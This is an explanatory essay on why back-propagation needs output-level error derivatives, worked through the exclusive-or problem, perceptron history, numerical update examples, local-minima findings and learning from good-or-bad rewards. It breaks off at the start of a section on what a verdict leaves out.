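# Why back-propagation needs an explicit teaching signal, and how networks learn when feedback is only good or bad

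## Learning networks, two kinds of feedback and the exclusive-or problem

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many copies of one simple calculation. Each copy, called a unit, takes in a few numbers, combines them and passes on a single number. The network's weights are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and they determine what the network computes. Training a network means changing the weights until it produces the outputs its builders want. Back-propagation is the standard way to work out those changes when the units are arranged in several layers. It starts with an error at the outputs and works backwards, layer by layer, to find a correction for every weight.

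The error at a network's outputs normally comes from comparing them with a correct answer. Often nobody has a correct answer, and the only feedback is whether the result was good or bad, as when a robot falls over or a reader dislikes an essay. What back-propagation can do in these cases depends on exactly what information it gets from a correct answer. The exclusive-or problem, a small problem that researchers were already discussing in the early 1960s, makes this fairly easy to see.

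### Units, weights, loss and gradient

A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a number called the bias. For example, a unit with inputs x₁ and x₂ might have weights w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = −0.4 and bias b = 0.1. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the sum is 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.3. When both inputs are 1, the sum is −0.1.

The unit then turns this sum into an output. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise, so it gives 1 for a sum of 0.3 and 0 for a sum of −0.1. A logistic unit replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), and gives 0.57 and 0.48 for the same two sums. A linear unit outputs the sum unchanged. Some writers leave out the bias and test whether the sum of the weighted inputs exceeds a threshold θ, which is equivalent to setting b = −θ.

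A small drawback of the smooth curve is that a logistic unit cannot reach exactly 0 or 1 without infinitely large weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, therefore typically trained their networks towards 0.1 and 0.9 when they wanted 0 and 1. But the curve has a usable slope everywhere, whereas a threshold unit is flat on both sides of its jump, so a slight change in a weight usually leaves its output unchanged.

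A network's units form layers. Input units hold the data, output units give the result, and any units in between are hidden units. Rumelhart and his co-authors count layers of units, so a network whose inputs connect directly to its outputs has two layers. It is now more common to count layers of adjustable weights, so the same network has one.

Training also requires a loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. A common choice is loss = ½(t − o)², where t is the wanted output and o is the actual output. The ½ serves only to simplify the derivative. Suppose the unit above is linear, its inputs are 1 and 0, and the wanted output is 1. It outputs 0.3, so the loss is ½ × 0.7² = 0.245.

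The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the loss changes when that weight changes and the others stay fixed. In the example, the slope for w₁ is −(t − o) × x₁ = −0.7. The slope for the bias is also −0.7, since a bias behaves like a weight on an input that is always 1. The slope for w₂ is zero, because x₂ was 0 and so w₂ did not affect the output. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, w₁ becomes 0.27 and b becomes 0.17. The output rises to 0.44 and the loss drops to about 0.157.

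### Targets and rewards

The wanted output in that example is a target, the output the network should have given for that input. The target does not depend on what the network did, so it would still have been 1 if the unit had produced 0.9 or −5. A reward is a single number that scores the output the network actually gave, without specifying any other output. A verdict is a reward with only two values, good and bad.

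Take a network that sorts pictures of handwritten digits and has ten output units, one per digit. Someone shows it a 7 and it answers 1. The target for this picture is a list of ten numbers, a 1 for the "seven" unit and a 0 for each of the others, and subtraction gives every output unit an error of its own. The verdict on the same answer is "bad", which rules out one digit and leaves nine. (With a single output that can only be 0 or 1 the difference disappears, because a wrong 0 should have been a 1. Such cases make verdicts look more informative than they usually are.)

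Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, often distinguish between instructive and evaluative feedback. According to a set of lecture slides, *Evaluative Feedback Week #2*, instructive feedback is independent of the action taken, while purely evaluative feedback depends entirely on it. A learner that receives only evaluations must actively try alternatives, compare the resulting evaluations and have some way of favouring the better ones (Barto, 1995). In a university lecture, Jordan (2025) gives the example of a language model that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward stays at zero until the text ends, when the model receives a single score for the whole text.

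Both ideas were around in the 1960s. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), a mathematical study of early learning networks, describes a popular image of a brain-like machine that learns from feedback that is only good or bad. When the machine does something bad, its teachers weaken "the connections that were involved", and perhaps they do the opposite to reward it. The training procedure that had a mathematical guarantee used a more specific "error signal", which moved the weights in the right direction after each mistake.

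### The one-layer rule

That procedure fits on one line:

change in weight = rate × (target − output) × input

Rumelhart and colleagues call this the delta rule and credit it to Widrow and Hoff, two Stanford engineers, in 1960. For a linear unit it is gradient descent on the squared error, as the worked example already showed: the slope for w₁ was −(t − o) × x₁, and the step went the other way. (Strictly, the match is exact only if the weights wait until all the examples have gone by. With a small learning rate the departure is negligible.)

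The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used a rule of the same form for threshold units in his perceptron, a learning machine of the late 1950s. With threshold units, target minus output can only be +1, 0 or −1, so the rule leaves the weights unchanged when the output is right and otherwise raises or lowers them by a fixed amount. The table shows a unit learning the OR function, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. All weights start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and the four input pairs repeat in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. Only the steps at which the unit was wrong are listed.

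| Sweep | Input | Sum | Output | Target | w₁, w₂, b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

After four corrections, the unit is right on every input and the weights stop changing. More generally, the perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that if any setting of the weights gets every pattern right, the procedure will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections.

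In this rule, the input arrives along the connection, the unit produces the output, and the rate is a constant chosen in advance. Only the target has to come from outside. In a network with several output units, the rule applies to each unit separately and needs a separate target for each. If a unit has no target, the bracket (target − output) has no value, so the rule can't give even a rough correction.

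### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | OR | AND | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No single threshold unit computes the last column. Suppose one did, with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b. Its sum would have to be above zero exactly where the column has a 1:

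- input 00: b ≤ 0
- input 01: w₂ + b > 0
- input 10: w₁ + b > 0
- input 11: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

The conditions for 01 and 10 add up to require that w₁ + w₂ + 2b be greater than zero, while those for 00 and 11 require that it be zero or less. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy both requirements. A logistic unit has the same limitation if any output above 0.5 counts as a 1, because its output exceeds 0.5 exactly when its weighted sum, including the bias, exceeds zero.

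The four possible inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, can be drawn as the corners of a square. A threshold unit divides the square with a straight line and outputs 1 on one side of it. For AND, the line separates 11 from the other corners, and for OR, it separates 00. Functions that allow such a line are called linearly separable. Exclusive-or is not linearly separable, because its two 1s are at opposite corners and any line that has both of them on one side has at least one of the 0s there too. Rumelhart and colleagues attribute the problem to similarity. A network without hidden units tends to give similar outputs for inputs that overlap, but exclusive-or requires the same output for 00 and 11, which have nothing in common.

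The one-layer rule fails on exclusive-or even with a target for every input. Starting again from zero, with the same order of inputs and a rate of 1, it reaches w₁ = −1, w₂ = 0, b = 1 by the end of the second sweep. In the third sweep the unit gets all four inputs wrong and the four corrections cancel, so the sweep ends on the weights it began with. Every later sweep repeats the third. Better feedback would not help, because no setting of the weights gives the right output for all four inputs.

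A smooth loss does not solve this problem. Freedman (2019), in *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem*, finds the best linear fit by summing the squared errors over the four inputs (without the ½) and setting the gradient to zero. The solution is w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0, b = 0.5, which outputs 0.5 for every input and has a total loss of 1. A constant output of 0 or 1 is right on two of the four inputs, but its loss is 2, higher than that of the linear fit, which is never right. Gradient descent moves toward the same solution. Starting from zero weights, where the loss is 2, one step at a rate of 0.1 reduces the loss to 1.12 and a second reduces it to 1.04, but further steps can never bring it below 1.

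### A solution with two hidden units

Two hidden units are enough to compute exclusive-or. One computes OR, giving 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0, and the other computes AND, giving 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0. The output unit computes OR minus AND, with a weight of +1 from the OR unit, a weight of −1 from the AND unit and a bias of −0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | OR unit | AND unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
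|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |

The hidden units have recoded the problem so that the inputs 01 and 10, which sat at opposite corners of the square, both reach the output unit as (1, 0). A straight line can separate that point from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The recoding has to be nonlinear, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so linear hidden units would add nothing.

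The design extends to parity, the problem of deciding whether an odd number of inputs are on, which is the same as exclusive-or when there are two inputs. Rumelhart and colleagues describe a parity network in which one hidden unit comes on when at least one input is on, another when at least two are, and so on. The weights from these units to the output alternate between +1 and −1, so with two inputs the network computes OR minus AND. They also draw a smaller network for exclusive-or, with direct connections from the inputs to the output and only one hidden unit, which computes AND. The direct weights are +1 each, and the hidden unit's weight to the output is −2, which cancels the two inputs when both are on.

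In that smaller network, the hidden unit acts as a third input to the output unit. Freedman adds a third input by hand. He includes a column x₃ equal to x₁ times x₂, and ordinary linear regression then finds x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃, which matches exclusive-or exactly. He notes that in general one does not know in advance which new input to add.

The lack of targets for the hidden units begins to matter here. If a teacher supplied the OR and AND columns along with the exclusive-or column, the one-layer rule could train all three units separately, since each would have a linearly separable problem. But the exclusive-or problem specifies only the last column, and a teacher can't work out the other two from it, because more than one set of hidden columns will do. For example, the network is also correct on all four inputs if one hidden unit computes "x₁ and not x₂", the other computes "x₂ and not x₁",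 and the output unit computes the OR of the two. For the input 01, the first hidden unit should give 1 in the OR-minus-AND network but 0 in this one. The right answer for a hidden unit therefore depends on the rest of the network, which is not yet settled during training.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what was missing

Several parts of the story most people hear about perceptrons are wrong, including its description of the theorem. In that story, Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that a perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or, and researchers then gave up on neural networks.

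The perceptron in Minsky and Papert's book has two stages. The first is a set of partial predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on parts of a picture. The second is a single threshold unit that adds up the weighted answers. Only the weights and the threshold are adjustable. If any test were allowed, there would be nothing to prove, because one test could compute the desired answer by itself. Minsky and Papert therefore restricted the tests, in one version by the diameter of the area each may cover, and in another by the number of points each may examine, which they call the order. A perceptron of order two can compute exclusive-or on two points with the tests "x₁ is on", "x₂ is on" and "both are on", weighted 1, 1 and −2, which makes it equivalent to the smaller network.

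They prove that for parity, at least one test has to examine every point in the picture, however large the picture is, so the machine no longer combines only small pieces of local evidence. They also prove that no diameter-limited perceptron can compute connectedness, that is, whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof uses four long figures that differ only at their two ends, which are too far apart for any one test to cover both. The first figure is disconnected. Changing either end alone makes it connected, but changing both leaves it disconnected. The weighted total must therefore start at or below the threshold, and each change alone must raise it above. Making both changes adds both increases, so the total is even higher and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected. If x₁ stands for the left end and x₂ for the right, these are the four exclusive-or inequalities again.

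Limiting the order of the tests instead of their diameter does not solve the problem of detecting connectedness. Minsky and Papert report that on a grid of 100 by 100 points, each test would have to look at many hundreds of points. They were also unimpressed by the convergence theorem, because a machine with finitely many settings could find a correct one by trying them all. The speed of training therefore matters more, and they found that for some geometric problems the training time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture.

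None of this covers networks with adjustable hidden layers, and nobody at the time thought such networks were unable to represent exclusive-or. The book's own list of perceptron families includes a network with a hidden layer, the Gamba perceptron, in which each test is a threshold unit that takes the whole picture as input. Rumelhart and colleagues credit Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a large enough hidden layer, with the right connections, can recode the inputs to make any mapping possible. Seeing this takes no deep mathematics. Liu, in the essay *The Perceptron Controversy*, recalls hearing the usual story and needing only a few minutes to design a two-layer network for exclusive-or. Liu then noticed that one unit can compute NAND (the opposite of AND), from which engineers can build every other logic function.

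The limitation was also already known. In a 1961 review, eight years before *Perceptrons*, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate what one layer could not do. He named several layers as the most attractive remedy, but added that nobody had found a general criterion for teaching the intermediate ones. Rosenblatt listed an efficient training scheme for the earlier connections as an unsolved problem in his 1962 book. At Stanford, Widrow's group had a procedure that, after a wrong output, altered whichever first-layer units could correct it with the least change. In effect, it made up targets for hidden units. It worked in small experiments but was not guaranteed to work in general, and Widrow later said that he turned to other work because of the failure to find a general rule.

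By about 1966 his group had moved to adaptive filters and antennas, where the one-layer rule was a great success. The neural-network team at the Stanford Research Institute, short of money and unable to train more than one layer, had moved to robotics and symbolic AI. So two of the leading American groups had left the field some three years before the book appeared. The book still had some influence, since it offered theorems when neural-network researchers had few. Near the end, it also gave an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to many layers would prove sterile, though it called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. It is hard to say how much the book contributed to the decline. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword*, written for a reissue of the book, thinks that whether it killed perceptron research is the wrong question, and would rather ask what its authors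 had understood that the researchers of the sixties had missed. The dates do show that exclusive-or did not halt the field by itself, and the people who left remembered the obstacle as the lack of a rule for training hidden units.

In 1985, according to Rumelhart and colleagues, there was still a simple, guaranteed learning rule for networks without hidden units but no equally powerful rule for networks with them. They describe three responses to this problem. Some researchers let the hidden units organise themselves by unsupervised rules, with no outside pressure to make them useful for the task. Others chose the hidden representation by hand. A few looked for procedures that would learn it, among them Barto and his colleagues, who worked with units that behave partly at random. Back-propagation is another such procedure. It needs no targets for hidden units because it calculates an error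 for each of them from the errors of the units it feeds. It still needs targets for the output units. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a procedure that reduces the difference between the network's actual output and "the desired output vector", which somebody has to supply.

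## How back-propagation turns a target into a correction for every weight

The one-layer rule can't be applied to hidden units because it uses the difference (target − output), and a hidden unit has no known target. Back-propagation replaces that difference by calculating how fast the loss would fall if the hidden unit's weighted sum rose slightly.

### The forward pass and the backward pass

Take a network with one hidden layer of logistic units. Input xᵢ reaches hidden unit j through the weight vᵢⱼ, and the output of that unit, hⱼ, reaches output unit k through the weight wⱼₖ. Biases count as weights on an input that is always 1. The forward pass computes one layer after the other, with σ standing for the logistic curve:

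- hⱼ = σ(aⱼ), where aⱼ is the sum of vᵢⱼ × xᵢ over all inputs
- oₖ = σ(sₖ), where sₖ is the sum of wⱼₖ × hⱼ over all hidden units
- loss = ½ × the sum of (tₖ − oₖ)² over all output units

The backward pass begins with the output error, the derivative of the loss with respect to each output:

∂loss/∂oₖ = −(tₖ − oₖ)

The target is used only in this step. The remaining steps use only the output errors, the weights and the values that the units computed during the forward pass.

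An output unit's output depends on its weights only through the weighted sum. Where the output is o, the slope of the logistic curve is o(1 − o), so multiplying the output error by this slope gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the sum. Rumelhart and colleagues reverse the sign, so that a positive value means that raising the sum would lower the loss, and write the result as δ (delta):

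δₖ = (tₖ − oₖ) × oₖ(1 − oₖ)

A hidden unit has no target, but its effect on the output units is known. If hⱼ rises by a tiny amount ε, the sum at output unit k rises by wⱼₖ × ε, and this lowers the loss by δₖ × wⱼₖ × ε. Adding up these effects over all the output units, and multiplying by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve, gives

δⱼ = hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) × the sum of wⱼₖ × δₖ over all output units

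Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units through weights of 2 and 1, and the output units' deltas are 0.1 and −0.05. The weighted sum of these deltas is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The hidden unit's delta is positive because raising its activity would help the first output more than it would hurt the second.

Once every unit has a delta, one rule covers all the weights:

change in weight = rate × δ of the receiving unit × output of the sending unit

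This has the same form as the one-layer rule and is identical to it for a linear output unit, whose slope is 1. In a network with more hidden layers, the formula for δⱼ applies again at each layer, with the layer above in place of the output units. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, points out that the backward pass is much like the forward pass except that it is entirely linear in the errors. If every output error doubles, so does every correction in the network.

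### One update in numbers

This example uses a logistic version of the OR-minus-AND network. Hidden units A and B both have input weights of 1 and 1, but A has a bias of −0.5 and B has a bias of −1.5. The output unit has a weight of 1 from A, a weight of −1 from B and a bias of 0. The input is (1, 0), the target is 1 and the learning rate is 1.

| | Hidden unit A | Hidden unit B | Output unit |
|---|---|---|---|
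| Weighted sum | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.245 |
| Output | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.561 |
| Slope | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.246 |
| δ | +0.0254 | −0.0254 | +0.108 |

The first two rows come from the forward pass. The output error is −(1 − 0.561) = −0.439, and multiplying by the slope and reversing the sign gives the output unit's delta, 0.108. The delta of A is then 0.235 × 1 × 0.108 = 0.0254. The delta of B is 0.235 × (−1) × 0.108 = −0.0254. The weights change as follows:

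| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to output | 1 | 0.108 × 0.622 = +0.067 | 1.067 |
| B to output | −1 | 0.108 × 0.378 = +0.041 | −0.959 |
| Output bias | 0 | +0.108 | 0.108 |
| x₁ to A | 1 | +0.0254 | 1.025 |
| x₁ to B | 1 | −0.0254 | 0.975 |
| x₂ to A, x₂ to B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bias of A | −0.5 | +0.0254 | −0.475 |
| Bias of B | −1.5 | −0.0254 | −1.525 |

A second forward pass with the new weights gives an output of 0.607, and the loss is down from 0.096 to 0.077.

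The output unit's target and the current weights determine the direction of the corrections for both A and B, without anyone specifying what A and B should have computed. B's correction is negative only because its weight to the output is negative, and it would have been positive if that weight had been +1. With a target of 0 instead of 1, every correction in the table would have the opposite sign and be about 1.28 times as large, because the gap between output and target would be 0.561 instead of 0.439.

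The update also made the outputs for 00 and 11 worse. Both should be 0, but they rose from 0.549 to 0.586 and 0.599. Before the update, the network hardly distinguished these inputs from 01 and 10, for which it gave 0.561. Most of the first correction raises the output for every input, and the corrections for 00 and 11 will reverse most of that increase. Only a small part of the correction is left to separate the two kinds of input, which helps explain why such a small problem takes hundreds of sweeps.

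However, training can't start from equal weights. If A and B had the same incoming and outgoing weights, they would always have the same deltas and receive the same corrections, so the pair would act as a single hidden unit. Rumelhart and colleagues avoid this by starting from small random weights.

### The results of 1986

The derivation shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss, but it does not show that doing so leads to a useful solution. With hidden units, the loss can have local minima, which are weight settings that no small change improves even though a better setting exists. Rumelhart and colleagues presented the gradient calculation as their theoretical contribution, and the finding that local minima were not a serious problem as their empirical one.

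They trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times. One network, with a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output, took 558 sweeps to learn it. Its hidden unit came on when neither input was on and then switched the output off, whereas in the hand-built solution the hidden unit computes AND. Yves Chauvin, a student in their laboratory, varied the number of hidden units in networks without direct connections. The average number of presentations fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. With eight hidden units, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.75 cut the average from about 450 to about 68, but even higher rates made training unstable.

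The other tasks were also small. The numbers in the table are for single reported solutions, except those for T and C, which cover several runs.

| Task | Hidden units | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, with direct connections | 1 | 558 |
| Parity of four inputs | 4 | 2,825 |
| Whether six inputs are symmetric about the centre | 2 | 1,208 |
| Adding two two-bit numbers | 3 | 3,020 |
| Copying three bits, or inverting them if a fourth is on | 3 | under 5,000 |
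| Telling a T from a C in any position and rotation | a grid with shared weights | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Relatives in two family trees | 30, in three layers | 1,500 |

Some of the solutions surprised the researchers, who had not expected two hidden units to be enough to detect symmetry in inputs of any length. In the solution for six inputs, each hidden unit has weights in the ratio 1:2:4 on one side of the centre and the same weights with opposite signs on the other. The weighted inputs from a symmetric pattern therefore cancel exactly, while any other pattern leaves a remainder.

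In their letter to *Nature*, Rumelhart and colleagues used the family-tree task to test whether hidden units learn anything general. The two trees, one English and one Italian, have the same shape and together contain 24 people. The input is a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and the targets mark the right relatives. The network trained on 100 of the 104 facts and then answered the other four correctly. Each person had a separate input unit and a separate output unit, so neither the input nor the output encoding grouped people. Yet some hidden units came to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family. These features had no targets of their own, and emerged because they reduced the output errors.

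### How often training got stuck

Two of the hundreds of exclusive-or runs failed. Both networks had two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output, and both ended up giving the right output for 00 and 10 but 0.5 for 01 and 11. One had been trained on each pattern 6,587 times by then, and further training only made its weights larger. Rumelhart and colleagues took this state to be a local minimum.

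Mathematicians later showed that it was not quite a local minimum. *XOR has no local minima* (Hamey, 1998) and *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network* (Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, 1999) analysed the network with two hidden units. The second paper proved that from any finite setting of the weights there is a path to zero error that goes downhill all the way. Local minima exist only where a hidden unit is saturated, with its output at the very end of its range, for at least two of the patterns. A logistic unit saturates only if its weights are infinite or the computer rounds its output to 0 or 1. Such rounding would explain why experiments with higher numerical precision find fewer "local minima". The growing weights in 1986 fit this account. For the network with one hidden unit and direct connections, *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network Has Only Global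 Minima* (Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, 1996) had already proved that training will in the limit reach zero error with probability one.

A downhill path may still be too long to be useful. In cybertronai's *XOR*, a recent software re-run of the experiment, 25 of 30 random starts solved the problem within 5,000 sweeps with two hidden units, and 29 of 30 did so with one hidden unit and direct connections. That is a much higher failure rate than in 1986. The starting weights may be one reason, since they came from a wider range than the *Nature* letter reports for its symmetry network. *Scenes from Exclusive-Or*, a study of many random starts, found that the size of the initial weights strongly affects how much training times vary. Some of the failed runs may also have been slow rather than stuck, since both kinds of run would miss the 5,000-sweep cut-off.

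Binary addition was the only task on which Rumelhart and colleagues could reliably find a poor local minimum. The smallest network that can add two two-bit numbers has two hidden units, one feeding the other. In about half the runs, the wrong unit learned to compute the exclusive-or of the low-order bits, which left the other without access to the carry. The network then got every sum right except 3 + 3, for which it answered 4. With one extra hidden unit, it always solved the problem. In their letter, they report more generally that poor minima turned up only in networks with just enough connections for the task, and that a few additional connections provide paths around the barriers that create these minima.

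By 1989 Hinton was more worried about speed. He estimated that learning time on an ordinary computer grew roughly as the cube of the number of weights. He judged back-propagation, as it then stood, inadequate for larger tasks, though it now trains language models with many billions of weights.

### A derivative is necessary, a teacher is not

Back-propagation computes each hidden delta as a sum over the deltas in the layer above, so it has to start from the derivative of some score with respect to each output unit's output. The later steps are the same wherever those derivatives came from. The derivation therefore doesn't show that back-propagation needs a teacher who knows the right answer, as is often claimed.

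The small network above can show this. Suppose that its score is simply its output, the higher the better, so that the loss is −o. The output error is then −1 whatever the input. For the input (1, 0), the output unit's delta is 0.246 and the hidden deltas are +0.058 and −0.058, and the weight changes follow as before. There is no target anywhere in this calculation. (Training on this score would push the output towards 1 for all four inputs, so it's no way to learn exclusive-or. A derivative is enough to run the backward pass, but whether the result is any good depends on the score.)

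People also used the same calculation for purposes unrelated to teaching. Numerical analysts call it the reverse mode of differentiation, and *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) traces it back to the 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa, then a student in Helsinki, thought of it in 1970 as a way to estimate how rounding errors in a long computation affect its final result. For this he needed the derivative of the result with respect to every intermediate value, but he did not need a correct answer to compare the result with.

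Cases where a target exists without anyone having to work it out are more important for learning. Rumelhart and his co-authors included one among their small tasks, an encoder network with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, where the target is the input itself. Copying would be trivial if the inputs connected directly to the outputs. With only three hidden units in between, the network has to find a code that distinguishes eight patterns. It found one close to binary numbering, though some units settled at 0.5 instead of 0 or 1.

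Hinton called this self-supervised back-propagation and presented it as a remedy for the standard form's need for an external supervisor to specify the outputs. By 1989 researchers had used it to compress images and speech. He also listed other sources of targets. A network can predict one patch of an image from the patches around it, or the next item in a sequence from earlier items. If each unit in the middle layer has as its target the value it had for the previous input, the network learns codes that change slowly over time.

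Language models get most of their training by predicting the next token in a text. The model reads part of the text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The target is 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for all the others. Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the", and the model gives "mat" 0.2, "sofa" 0.5 and "moon" 0.3. If the next word is "mat", the differences between target and output are +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. As with the handwritten digits, every output unit gets its own error, but this time nobody had to label the example. The writer of the sentence wasn't correcting the model, and the target is only what came next, which may be false or badly worded. Data provide plenty of such targets when the aim is to imitate them, but none when the aim is an output that no data contain.

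A target can also be less detailed than the outputs it corrects. Hinton describes a speech network with one output unit per phoneme (a basic speech sound), each of which gives a stream of values over time. The training data recorded which phoneme occurred but not when. The network's designers therefore added up each unit's values over the whole recording and required a total of 1 for the phoneme that occurred and 0 for the rest. The error at every moment is then the difference between the desired total and the actual one. After training, the network could locate phonemes in time, although it had never been given their timing. The method worked because the designers had written the formula that converts outputs to totals and could differentiate it.

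### Why supervised tasks fit so well

In supervised learning, the designers choose the loss, so they know its formula and can work out its derivative. They can also choose a loss that makes the derivative more useful. With squared error, a logistic output unit's worst mistakes lead to some of the smallest corrections. If the target is 1 and the output is 0.001, the slope o(1 − o) is about 0.001, and so is the delta. Hinton recommends a different loss, cross-entropy, for outputs that represent probabilities. For a target of 1 it is −log(o), which grows without limit as the output approaches 0. Its derivative contains a factor that cancels the slope, so the delta becomes target minus output, here 0.999. The differences in the "mat" example are deltas of this kind.

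The other advantage of back-propagation is that it takes less computation than measuring each slope directly. Direct measurement requires no calculus, only changing a weight slightly and running the network again. In the worked example, raising the x₁-to-A weight from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss from 0.09639 to 0.09614, which gives a slope of about −0.025, in agreement with the backward pass. Measuring all nine weights this way takes ten forward passes, including one with the original weights for comparison. A network with a billion weights would need a billion and one passes for a single example.

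The backward pass can compute all the slopes at once because most of the computation is shared between weights. Each connection takes one multiplication in the forward pass, weight times input, and two in the backward pass, one to pass the delta down and one to find the weight change. Together, the two passes take about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone, however many weights there are. Griewank derives the same factor of three for any calculation made up of additions and multiplications, if only the multiplications are counted. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, give a factor of five as a common bound for computing a gradient in general. The backward pass also needs the values from the forward pass in reverse order, so a program has to keep them in memory or recompute some of them.

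This efficiency holds only when the calculation ends in a single number. Griewank stresses that for a function with many separate results, the computation needed to find all the derivatives can grow in proportion to the number of results. A loss meets the condition because it adds the errors of all the output units into one total. A reward also meets it, but the backward pass needs the formula that leads from the outputs to that number. When a robot falls over, its reward depends on how its joints and the floor responded to its motor commands, and on somebody's judgement, but the network receives only the final value.

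## What a good-or-bad verdict leaves out

Without a formula that leads from the outputs to the reward, back-propagation may seem unable to use a verdict at all. The argument has four steps:

1. The backward pass starts from the derivative of a score with respect to each output.
2. When the score comes from the world, nobody knows how it depends on the outputs.
3. Without knowing that, nobody can supply the derivative.
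4. So the backward pass has nothing to start from.

Back-propagation cannot use a good-or-bad verdict directly, but it can use derivatives that another method has estimated from many such verdicts.

### Testing the argument

The first step follows from the derivation of the hidden deltas. Each output unit needs its own error, but that error doesn't have to come from a supervisor, as the earlier example of a network scored by its own output showed. Munro went further in 1987 and argued that back-propagation needs a "supervisor", because it can learn only if each output unit receives "detailed error information".

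People understand the link between outputs and score better for some tasks than for others. An engineer may be able to write down the equations of a robot arm, or fit a model to recordings of its movements, but nobody has comparable equations for a reader's dislike of an essay. Barto (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*, describes how a model of the arm can translate an error in the position of the hand into errors in the commands that moved it. Back-propagation can then use those command errors as its teaching signal.

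Even a complete formula would not help if the score is a verdict on a definite answer. Suppose the digit network is shown a 7 and gives 0.6 to "one" and 0.3 to "seven". Its answer is the digit with the highest number, so it answers 1 and the verdict is bad. If the number for "seven" rises to 0.31, neither the answer nor the verdict changes. Like the output of a threshold unit, the verdict is flat on both sides of its jump, so a slight change in any of the ten outputs does not affect it. All ten derivatives are therefore zero, and the backward pass leaves the weights unchanged.

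The flatness disappears if the network picks its answer at random, using its ten outputs as the probabilities. Its chance of a good verdict on this picture is then 0.3, the output for "seven", and raising that output to 0.31 raises the chance to 0.31. (The other nine outputs have to fall slightly to keep the total at 1.) Each verdict is still only good or bad, but the average over many attempts, called the expected reward, now changes smoothly with the outputs and therefore with the weights.

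A learner can estimate the slope of this average without a formula. Suppose a unit outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Output 1 gets a good verdict 80% of the time, and output 0 gets one 30% of the time. The expected reward is 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so its slope is 0.5, the difference between the two success rates. The learner can estimate both rates by counting how often each output succeeds, without knowing why one does better.

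Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. The expected reward is a definite function of the weights, though the learner does not have its formula. Each attempt and its reward still give an estimate of the function's slope for every weight. Assuming that the inputs and rewards come from probability distributions that do not change, these estimates are correct on average, though a single one can be far off or even have the wrong sign. The argument therefore fails at its third step, because a learner can obtain the derivative approximately without the formula.

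Once the output units have such estimates, the ordinary backward pass can compute estimates for the hidden units. In the worked example, hidden unit A's delta was 0.235 times the output unit's delta. Suppose two attempts give estimates of +0.3 and −0.1 for the output unit's delta, which average 0.1. Hidden unit A then receives +0.0705 and −0.0235, which average 0.0235, or 0.235 times 0.1. The backward pass preserves averages because it is linear in the errors. Williams therefore distinguishes back-propagation as a complete supervised method from the backward pass alone, which is only a way of applying the chain rule.

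### Four missing pieces of information

A good-or-bad verdict does not specify the right answer, the direction of improvement, or how much each output unit was to blame. If it comes late, it also does not specify how much each earlier action was to blame. Barto describes an experiment by Lipitkas and colleagues (1993) that helps distinguish these gaps. A network received the starting position of a simulated hand and the position it should reach. It produced six numbers, which set the forces at the joints for the whole movement. After the movement, the network received a single score, which was highest if the hand had stopped in the right place.

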